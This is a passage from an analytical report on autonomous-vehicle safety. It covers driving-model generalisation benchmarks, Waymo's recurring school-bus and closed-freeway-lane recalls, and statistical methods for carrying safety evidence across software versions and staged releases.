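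Results also depend on how the benchmark scores a run. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that scores based on reaching the goal can't distinguish a failure from a correct stop in front of a gap that is too narrow. It proposes varying the gap, certifying each version as passable or blocked, and mapping where the driver starts to fail. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), one agent completed 85% of its long CARLA routes but scored only 3 out of 100 because of its many violations, while another agent scored 6 largely by standing still.

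### New cities

According to *CityGen* (2026), the standard tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, don't measure how well a model handles a new city, because developers train and test on both cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained a model called SparseDrive on Boston alone and ran open-loop tests on real recordings from both cities. Its planned paths were off by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The measured collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This is a harsh test, because moving to a new city changes many things at once, and traffic in Singapore drives on the left. When the model could adapt itself during the test, the average error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 metres in one district, but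 only from 1.32 to 1.25 metres in another.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for work zones. After a model was trained on work zones in Los Angeles, its predicted paths improved in most of the 17 cities where it was tested, including cities absent from the training data. Training on all 17 cities provided a broader range of examples, but one city was enough to teach the model something general about work zones. This test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show that a car would drive through the zones safely.

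Practice in simulation can help where a developer has no local recordings. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a driving model from Singapore adapted to Boston and Pittsburgh this way and did much better than the unadapted version. This is useful for planned expansion, when the developer knows which city comes next, but less useful for unexpected changes.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

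*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Waymo researchers built from real rare events, with 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters selected 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about a third of that, leaving about 0.03% of driving. Some cities appear only in the test set.

The test is open-loop. Human raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model receives the score of the path it matches, with a deduction if it strays too far and a minimum of 4. This works better than measuring the distance from the recorded car's path, because a car may have several good ways to avoid a falling scooter. Models that came close to the recorded path didn't always get high scores from this method.

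In an internal comparison, training on the dataset's examples of rare scenes raised a simple model's score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several possible paths raised it to 7.39. Poutine, the best published entry that Xu and colleagues describe, used the raters' score as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test, but matching them also makes the score less useful as independent evidence of good driving.

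The dataset's selection criteria include flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic, so Waymo was collecting such scenes before its 2026 recalls over floodwater and an officer hidden by a truck. Having examples of a class evidently doesn't guarantee the software can handle every case in it.

### Do scale and broad pretraining produce class fixes?

The best argument for scale is that a large model may already have learned a general concept of a blocked lane from millions of images and descriptions of fallen trees, crashed trucks and roadworks. A few corrected examples would then only have to connect that concept to the right response, while a small model would have to learn the concept from those few examples.

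Several results support this. Li and colleagues found that many image classifiers treat a watermark as evidence that an image shows a cardboard box. Adding a watermark to test images lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by 27 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of a version of CLIP, trained on a much larger set of captioned images, by only 4. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), pretrained driving models did about as well in unseen simulated scenes as in familiar ones, while two simpler models did much worse in the unseen scenes. AutoAgent0's recovery system also worked better with the large general models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra than with a small model, whose output more often described things that weren't there.

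Xu and colleagues add that extra driving data from other sources clearly helped planners built on language models but barely helped another type. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets language models draw general lessons from different datasets. Their leaderboard gives only weak support for that explanation. AutoVLA was trained on three datasets and scored 7.56, while HMVLM, another language-model planner, was trained only on Waymo's and scored 7.74. The entries also differed in other ways, so the effect of the data is hard to isolate.

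Li and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on scale, since more data can contain more examples of the same shortcut. None of the models they tested was completely immune to the same watermark, and they found similar watermarks in the huge image collections used for pretraining. Some of the large pretrained models also relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did.

Language-model reasoning hasn't reliably solved the problem in driving either. SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, had one of the largest drops in performance in the Fail2Drive tests. When pedestrians were walking along the road, it often described a car or cyclist that didn't exist, and it crashed in 87% of those runs. Orion, which also uses a language model, had the smallest drop, but it succeeded on only about half of the familiar routes.

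A sensible explanation from the model doesn't show that the reasoning controls the car. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which driving models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned paths. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) also describes a disconnect between reasoning and planning, and offers a test for whether a model relies on shortcuts such as the car's current motion or the wording of its instructions. A developer who checks a correction by asking the model why it stopped could easily be misled.

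Most of this evidence comes from research models much smaller than the best general models and trained on far less driving than Waymo or Tesla can collect, so a commercial system might generalise better. But no operator appears to have published results on variants written by people who had not seen the correction, and Waymo's corrections for school buses and closed lanes didn't last. Broad pretraining probably makes corrections fix the whole class more often, but not reliably enough for developers to skip testing on such variants.

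## Two Waymo defects that returned after correction

Waymo's corrections for school buses and closed freeway lanes have been tested on real roads for a long time. In both cases, the company found a cause, updated its fleet and filed a recall, but its cars later repeated the error.

A failure can return because the correction missed part of the original cause, or because something else produces the same behaviour. It can also seem to return because exposure has grown, but only if the correction didn't remove it completely. If a correction prevents nine failures in ten and the cars then meet ten times as many school buses, the number of violations stays the same.

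### The school-bus fault and its hotfix

In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes the school-bus fault to its release of August 20, 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature that keeps cars from holding up buses was older than the release, and Waymo says it hadn't caused this behaviour before.

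A test of the predictions alone might have missed this, because they could have been more accurate on average and still caused trouble in the part of the software that used them.

On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later judged it the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The two descriptions may refer to the same event, although the car only slowed in the first and stopped in the second.

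Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On October 30 the company decided to release a hotfix, an update outside its normal schedule, and it installed the hotfix on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. By then it had received 12 citations for the behaviour, dated from September 25 to November 14. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles.

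The hotfix changed a priority so that a car should now stay where it is for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the car seems to be in the way. Waymo doesn't say in the filing that it also corrected the predictions. If it didn't, its cars could still wrongly predict that they are blocking another vehicle, which could cause a different mistake in another situation. Waymo says it validated the hotfix before releasing it, but gives no results.

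In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the fault was old or new. Waymo should have found an old fault before the public did. If the fault was new, the company's earlier miles were driven with different software and didn't predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the view that the fault was new, at least for the cause it describes. The company had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release.

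### School-bus violations after the hotfix

The violations continued after November 17. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Austin's school district knew of 20 incidents by early January. At least four Austin violations came after the update, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi* (2026). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school, and it told Reuters that Waymo refused. The Reuters report is in the AI Incident Database.

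The best-documented violation occurred in Austin on January 12, 2026, after a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.

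This cause appears to differ from the one the recall addressed. The software also contributed, since a car that had confidently recognised the lights and stop arms would not have needed to request help.

The hotfix may even have made such mistakes more common, because a car that waits instead of driving on by itself has more occasions to request help. This is a guess, and checking it would require counting requests before and after the hotfix.

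There may have been other causes before the hotfix. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that the earlier rate wasn't zero. Some of those earlier passes may have been legal, for example on the far side of a divided road, so the phrase doesn't prove there were other causes.

Waymo also tested two cars for four hours in a parking lot with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The official who supplied the buses said that two or three more violations followed. The session probably gave Waymo a wider range of buses to test with, but it couldn't reproduce a busy street or a remote assistant with a poor view of the stop arm.

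The NTSB also lists a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but doesn't say why the car passed the bus. Public accounts don't give a cause for most of the later incidents. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for information including the software version and cause of each incident, any requests the car had made for remote help, and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). With the answers, an outsider could distinguish between the three explanations fairly well.

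#### What the recall query found

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006), covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy was inadequate, and will now look for the causes of those later incidents.

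The published counts differ. Claims Journal reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, Waymo listed 12 citations in its recall filing, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports eight Austin citations in NHTSA's notice. The counts cover different periods, and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA keeps its total confidential.

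If NHTSA's list includes all 12 cited events from before the update was complete, a majority after it would mean at least 13 later events. That would be serious for a fault that Waymo had called fixed, but it wouldn't show that the hotfix did nothing. If there were exactly 13 later events, all between November 17 and the end of March, the daily rate would have fallen by about 59%, from 12 events in 51 days to 13 in 134 days. With 30 events in that later period, the rate would hardly have changed.

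Waymo was also driving more. NHTSA put its driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was nearly twice that. The number of violations could therefore have stayed stable even as the rate per encounter fell. But more driving can't explain why any violations occurred after a complete fix, and we know something else went wrong in the January 12 case.

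### How long without a citation would be convincing?

Waymo told reporters in November that it had received no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny; St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The clean-run rule shows how much evidence of reliability that period without citations provides.

Twelve citations in the 51 days from September 25 to November 14 is a rate of 12/51, or 0.235 a day. A tenfold fall would bring the rate down to 0.0235 a day. At 95% confidence, the number of days without a citation that Waymo needs to show such a fall is:

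2.996 / 0.0235 ≈ 127 days

This assumes that the cars meet as many stopped school buses per day as they did in the autumn of 2025. It also treats the old rate as exactly known, although the count of 12 could easily have been eight or 16 by chance. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the requirement to about 145 days.

Calendar days are misleading because school buses don't run during school holidays, so robotaxis can't pass them illegally then. The 51 days contained 37 weekdays, so the old rate was about one citation every three school days. On that basis, Waymo needs 92 school days without a citation, or 105 if we allow for chance in the original count.

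Fleet growth has the opposite effect. If the cars meet twice as many stopped buses per day, each day without a citation provides twice as much evidence.

| Assumption | Days needed | School days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same exposure, old rate known exactly | 127 | 92 |
| Same exposure, allowing for chance in the 12 citations | 145 | 105 |
| Twice the exposure, old rate known exactly | 64 | 46 |

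If the last citation came at the end of March 2026, Waymo had gone 223 days without one by November 9. Only about 100 of those were school days if schools were closed from June to mid-August. That is between the table's figures of 92 and 105. Given the growth in Waymo's driving, it is probably enough, so the company's statement, if accurate, is fairly good evidence that citations have fallen at least tenfold.

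This is less certain for violations. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people who happen to see a violation. Extra driving in a city without cameras produces few citations whether or not the software has improved. The relevant mileage is therefore mainly Austin's, and the growth in Waymo's national mileage may overstate the growth there.

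A tenfold fall in the violation rate would still allow about six citations in a 180-day school year at the old exposure. The run without citations probably covers several software versions, which matters because the fault arrived with an update.

### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Within six months, its cars were driving into construction zones.

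| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| October 1 to November 6 | Not reported | 8 | Entered closed lanes |
| November 9 | Near Burlingame, California | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones |

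The spring entries come from Waymo's filing for recall 26E035, which the company amended on July 2 and NHTSA has published. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and correct the root causes.

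If faults are classified by behaviour, this one had already returned once before the recall, but in different circumstances. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the entrances to planned roadwork closures. In the Bay Area, they were already on the freeway and moved into a closed lane. A correction that helped cars stay off closed ramps might not have helped them stay out of a coned-off lane beside them.

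The remedy addressed both causes that Waymo had given, poor recognition and wrong priorities. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved the software's response to emergency vehicles in these zones, added operational measures for planned closures, and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. The correction was broader than the school-bus hotfix and allowed for a car failing to recognise a closure in time.

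The company began installing the update on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and finished the installation by June 29. The filing contains no test results, so it's hard to tell what convinced Waymo that the cars were ready.

### The return to freeways and the autumn entries

Eleven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn. The recall documents list eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three on November 9, according to Rivers. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days after the update, the last three cars drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

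KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes cars, almost certainly those three, entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. In the rolling-roadblock incident the next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's freeway ban took effect on November 11. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working and noted that they came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

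Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19. Claims Journal reports that the company was still working on a remedy and is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

Accounts of the recall differ on when the three cars near Burlingame entered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says they entered "on separate occasions", whereas the recall documents, as Rivers reports them, put the last three entries on a single day. Both can be right if the cars arrived at different times on November 9, which is the date to use.

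The sources also disagree about the size of the November recall. The Machine Record mentions a report that it covers 3,871 vehicles, but the recall documents list 4,488. The smaller number probably came from the June recall, which covered exactly 3,871 vehicles. The June recall included only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* explains, while the November one also includes the sixth generation. The old number seems to have spread to the school-bus story too. St-Pierre says that the recall query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own vehicles, which is right for a fleet of 3,871, but the share is about 65% for a fleet of 4,488.

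#### Was it the same fault?

The autumn entries into closed lanes clearly repeated the earlier behaviour. Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area in May, and other Waymo cars did the same in November. The second recall could look like a new problem because it is named for closed lanes and the first for "construction zones". The closed-lane category is broader, since police can close a lane after a crash without any construction, but the three entries on November 9 would also have fitted the construction-zone category.

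The cause of the autumn fault is less clear. Wilkins quotes a description of it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This resembles one of the two causes from June, the failure to recognise the zone, so the June update may have corrected the priorities but only partly corrected recognition. The description doesn't settle the question, because a car may recognise that a lane is closed and still fail to avoid it, in which case the priorities would be at fault again.

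The sixth-generation cars are another possible cause. The June recall didn't cover them, and they have different sensors, so a correction developed for the older cars might work less well in them. The autumn incidents involved both generations, according to Wilkins, so the newer cars can't be the only cause. Dividing each generation's incident count by its freeway miles would show how much the newer cars contributed.

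Greater exposure alone seems a weak explanation. The number of affected vehicles grew by 16% between the two recalls, partly because the second included the new generation. Freeway driving may have grown much faster, and road crews may have closed more lanes in the autumn, but Waymo's public accounts don't include freeway miles or the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

The list also starts oddly late, on October 1, more than three months after the cars returned to freeways. At a rate of eight entries in 37 days, there would have been about 21 over the summer. If there were none, something must have changed around the end of September, such as the software, the number of cars on freeways or the kind of roadwork they met. A regression in a later update would fit. But Waymo may have chosen to start counting on October 1, in which case there could have been earlier cases and no change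 to explain.

The raw totals can't show whether the June remedy helped. There were 13 entries in the spring list and 11 in the autumn one, but Waymo's June filing also mentions unspecified "other events", so the spring number is a minimum. The entries also came in groups. When five or seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, they may all have met one badly marked closure, so counting closures would be fairer than counting cars. The spring entries fell on at least three days, but the dates of the first eight autumn entries aren't public.

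The November 6 update was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, and its failure is easier to understand. For a car to avoid a closure, either the company has to know where the closure is or the car has to detect it in time. The company's information will be wrong if a crew sets out its cones late or in a different lane from the one planned. Something like this may have happened near Burlingame, but Waymo hasn't given enough detail to check.

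### Waymo's defence

Waymo says that the recalled school-bus behaviour led to no collisions, and that the autumn freeway entries led to no collisions or injuries. A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but federal investigators are treating that crash separately.

There were no collisions, but there were also too few events to show that the behaviour was safe. If each illegal pass carried a 22% chance of a collision, 12 passes would still all end safely about one time in 20. From the 12 cited passes, we can therefore rule out only a risk above 22%, and by the same standard, the 11 autumn freeway entries let us rule out only a risk above 24%. Nobody thinks the real risk was near those levels, but even a risk of one in a thousand would be unacceptable next to a school bus.

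Waymo's better argument in its filing is that the car's sensors and collision avoidance kept working while it passed the bus. A robotaxi that breaks the law may still brake for a child it can detect, while a distracted human driver may not. But drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child can suddenly step out from behind one. The school district's lawyer said that in one Austin incident, the student was still in the road when the car drove past.

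According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers when it announced the school-bus recall, pointing to its low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians. But that rate is an average across all situations. For school buses, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

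Koopman adds that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras reoffend. This contrasts sharply with Waymo, but the comparison isn't quite fair because one person meets far fewer stopped buses than software that drives a whole fleet. The figure does suggest that people expect a driver who gets a ticket not to repeat the offense.

Waymo also argues that recalls are "standard steps" in its safety process, and so a sign that its monitoring works. Much of this is true, since a company that monitored its cars less carefully would issue fewer recalls and its cars would be more dangerous. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known school-bus event even though no police officer had issued a citation, and engineers traced the cause within weeks. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them entered closed lanes, and it reported the problem to regulators itself,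 according to Quartz (2026).

But finding a failure helps only if the company then limits the harm. Waymo's cars kept driving during school hours for the 38 days between the first known school-bus event and the decision to release a hotfix. In the autumn, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times over five weeks before the November 6 update and three more times after it. They stayed on California's freeways until the state removed them, and Waymo announced its national halt only the following week.

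## Carrying safety evidence from one software version to the next

Suppose version A of a robotaxi's software has driven 100 million miles without causing a death. The company then releases version B, which changes only the module that predicts what other road users will do. How much of A's record counts as evidence about B?

Safety evidence from one version may not apply to the next, even when most of the software is the same, because a small change can introduce a serious fault, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed. Waymo still pools miles from many versions, which is close to counting all the earlier evidence. Even in simpler systems, finding out what an update affects takes a lot of testing. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) looks at five updates to a car's adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which can combine into 11 new configurations. The full set of 224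 tests takes 59 hours of simulation for each configuration, so testing all 11 would take 649 hours.

The opposite answer is that none of A's miles count. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, comes close to this. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write that the standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Discarding A's miles would also leave a robotaxi company with almost no evidence about B, which would need 275 million miles of its own without a death under the clean-run rule.

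A third answer is that A's miles count to the extent that the company can justify believing B is no worse than A. This seems right, but the company needs to express its confidence in that belief as a number and have a rule for combining that number with the miles.

### Extending the trend

Reliability growth models instead treat the whole series of versions as one improving system. The developer corrects the software after each failure, so the distance between failures should grow. The models fit a curve to past distances and extend it to predict the next one.

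*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the software. Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's mileage, and repeated this to check whether the placement mattered. After each disengagement, the models predicted the distance to the next one.

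The models' predictions differed, so Zhao and colleagues compared them with the disengagements that followed. For each disengagement, they noted each model's predicted probability that it would occur by the distance at which it did. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of these probabilities will be below 10%, half will be below 50%, and so on. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

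The researchers then recalibrated the models, adjusting each one's next prediction for its past bias. This removed most of the bias and brought the predictions closer together. They also compared the probability each model had assigned to the distances that actually occurred. After the 400th disengagement, four of the five models shown did about equally well, and the fifth, which was too optimistic, did worse. The best estimate at the end of the data was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

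That forecast is useful for planning tests, but it can't show that the latest release is safe. Suppose nine releases each cut the failure rate by 20%, and the tenth doubles it. The long-term trend still looks good, because the rate is 73% lower than at the start, even though the cars are twice as dangerous as they were under the ninth release. The model has no data from the tenth release until that release fails. The first disengagement may take a few thousand miles. If the release causes one death per 100 million miles, the wait for the first death would average about six months of Waymo's driving.

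Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, while another may miss a real danger. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so the count of disengagements could fall partly because they notice fewer problems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that relying on this count gives companies a reason to lower it instead of improving safety. They suggest that a growth model could still help an assessor choose a starting belief about a new version, if the model's high-confidence predictions have proved accurate.

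### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference to address this problem in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim.

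In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two versions. The claim is that B causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate in 2013. Call this limit p. The assessor states three beliefs:

- Neither version can have a death rate below 1 in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.
- With confidence θ, version A meets an engineering goal ε, which is a hundredth of the human rate. In the example, θ is 90%.
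- With confidence φ, version B has a death rate no higher than A's.

The prior must now cover pairs of rates, one for A and one for B. We can picture it as a total probability of 1 spread over a square, with A's rate along one side and B's along the other. Infinitely many ways of spreading the probability fit the three beliefs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable one puts all the probability on three points, provided that θ and φ add up to more than 1:

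- Both versions only just meet the goal. This has probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are just too dangerous to meet the limit. This has probability 1 − θ.
- A is almost perfect, and B is just too dangerous. This has probability 1 − φ.

Each point makes the evidence as weak as the beliefs allow. Software that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect by driving. In the third case, A's clean record is no evidence that B is safe, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record however bad B is.

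The update multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing no deaths. For a version with rate R that drives n miles, this is e^(−Rn), as in the clean-run rule. If A has driven a miles and B has driven b miles, the three cases end up with these weights:

- W₁ = (θ + φ − 1) · e^(−ε(a + b))
- W₂ = (1 − θ) · e^(−p(a + b))
- W₃ = (1 − φ) · e^(−pb)

B meets the limit only in the first case, so the guaranteed confidence in B is W₁ / (W₁ + W₂ + W₃).

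### A worked example

With θ at 90%, version A alone needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. This is far fewer than the 275 million the clean-run rule requires, because the assessor already had strong confidence in A. Now suppose A has driven those 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A.

| Case | Before any driving | After A's 69 million miles | After B's first 19 million |
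|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.881 |
| Both are just too dangerous | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| A is almost perfect, B is just too dangerous | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Guaranteed confidence in B | 89.0% | 93.9% | 95.0% |

With a 1% doubt about the update, B therefore needs 19 million further miles, or about five weeks of driving by Waymo's whole fleet. With no doubt, it would need none. If φ is 80%, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at around 170 million miles, and the formula gives 177 million.

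The table gives the answer to the original question, in which A has driven 100 million miles. It uses the same goal, limit and 90% belief about A.

| Confidence that B is no worse | Confidence in B at release | Further miles without a death for 95% | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.4% | None | None |
| 99% | 95.3% | None | None |
| 95% | 91.0% | 59 million | 15 weeks |
| 90% | 85.6% | 108 million | 28 weeks |
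| 80% | 74.8% | 172 million | 44 weeks |

In the last two rows, B needs more miles than the 69 million that A would have needed with no predecessor. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor who could justify the same 90% confidence for B directly could start from scratch and need only 69 million miles.

More driving with A doesn't solve this. If φ is 80%, B needs at least 161 million miles, however long A's record is. Once A has driven about 360 million miles without a death, the requirement starts to rise, because such a good record makes it more likely that A is almost perfect, and that is the case in which B fails. Salako and colleagues agree that nobody believes a very good A makes a bad B more likely, but none of the stated beliefs rules it out. An assessor with evidence against it can add a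 further belief based on that evidence and get a better result.

The weakest part of the example is probably the assessor's 90% confidence, before any road driving, that A is a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the assessor starts with 10% instead, A alone needs 476 million miles, more than the clean-run rule requires. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could be based on a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This would be harder for Waymo, because its onboard checking layer is itself AI-based.

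The two-version formula also covers only records without a death. In the single-version method, one death greatly increases the miles needed. After such a death, the developer with the same 90% belief would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below one death per 243 million miles.

### From winter to summer

The same method can apply when the software stays the same and the driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The paper counts scenarios instead of miles. The claim is that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000.

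The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor holds the second belief because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and only 9% of summer driving. There are no failures in either season.

After 200 summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. The researchers calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less because it doesn't remove the doubt about whether the software performs at least as well in summer as in winter.

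The reported percentages seem too high for the stated beliefs. Without winter evidence, the least favourable prior gives 82.7%. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that fits all the beliefs gives only 84.7%. The general conclusion that old evidence helps a little still holds, but the benefit in this example may be closer to two percentage points than five.

It is also unclear why a fall in difficult scenarios from 14% to 9% should justify 90% confidence rather than 80% or 99%. Summer might bring fewer wet roads but more cyclists and children. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder because a company can measure how the weather changes but can't easily measure how retraining has changed a network.

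### When the failure records lack detail

The other August 2026 study, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), shows that a conservative method can give an over-optimistic result if the data omit something important. The study considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A company's records might include the type of each failure or only the total number of failures.

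In the paper's example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. If there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the records include the type of error. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Restoring the earlier confidence takes roughly another 10 billion correct decisions if the records omit the type of error, and about 10 trillion if they include it. For 4,000 cars running around the clock, with the monitor in each making ten decisions a second, that is the difference between three days and eight years.

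The type of error matters because a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, even if it sometimes intervenes needlessly. One missed danger would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. A record of only "one failure" omits that evidence. The three days are the worst case only for an assessor who doesn't know the type of error.

The eight years also depend on the assessor believing that each type of error has some minimum rate, however small. If the assessor can state a minimum only for the two types combined, a single error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving restores it.

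These results assume that the records label errors correctly and that decisions are independent. Salako and Muhammad tested the independence assumption with a model in which one outcome affects the next. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a long run without errors eventually lowers the guaranteed confidence, because the car may have been driving in easy conditions. The results also apply only between significant software updates. The targets are illustrative, and the study doesn't convert errors by the monitor into crashes, so the eight-year figure is not a forecast for any real fleet.

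A company that wants to carry evidence across versions should record the type of every failure along with the software version. The total number of failures could stay the same from version A to version B even if the failures shifted from needless braking to missed pedestrians.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also limit how much it relies on a new version until it has safety evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". If a few cars drive without a mishap, the company can justify a larger fleet for a while, and that fleet produces more evidence.

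One method starts with the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. It then calculates a "confidence horizon", the further distance the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. This horizon is a fixed multiple of the distance already driven. The reasoning is similar to that behind Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound.

| Starting confidence in no dangerous faults | Horizon at 95% confidence |
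|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the past distance |
| 82% | 1 times |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 93% | 10 times |
| 95% | 100 times |

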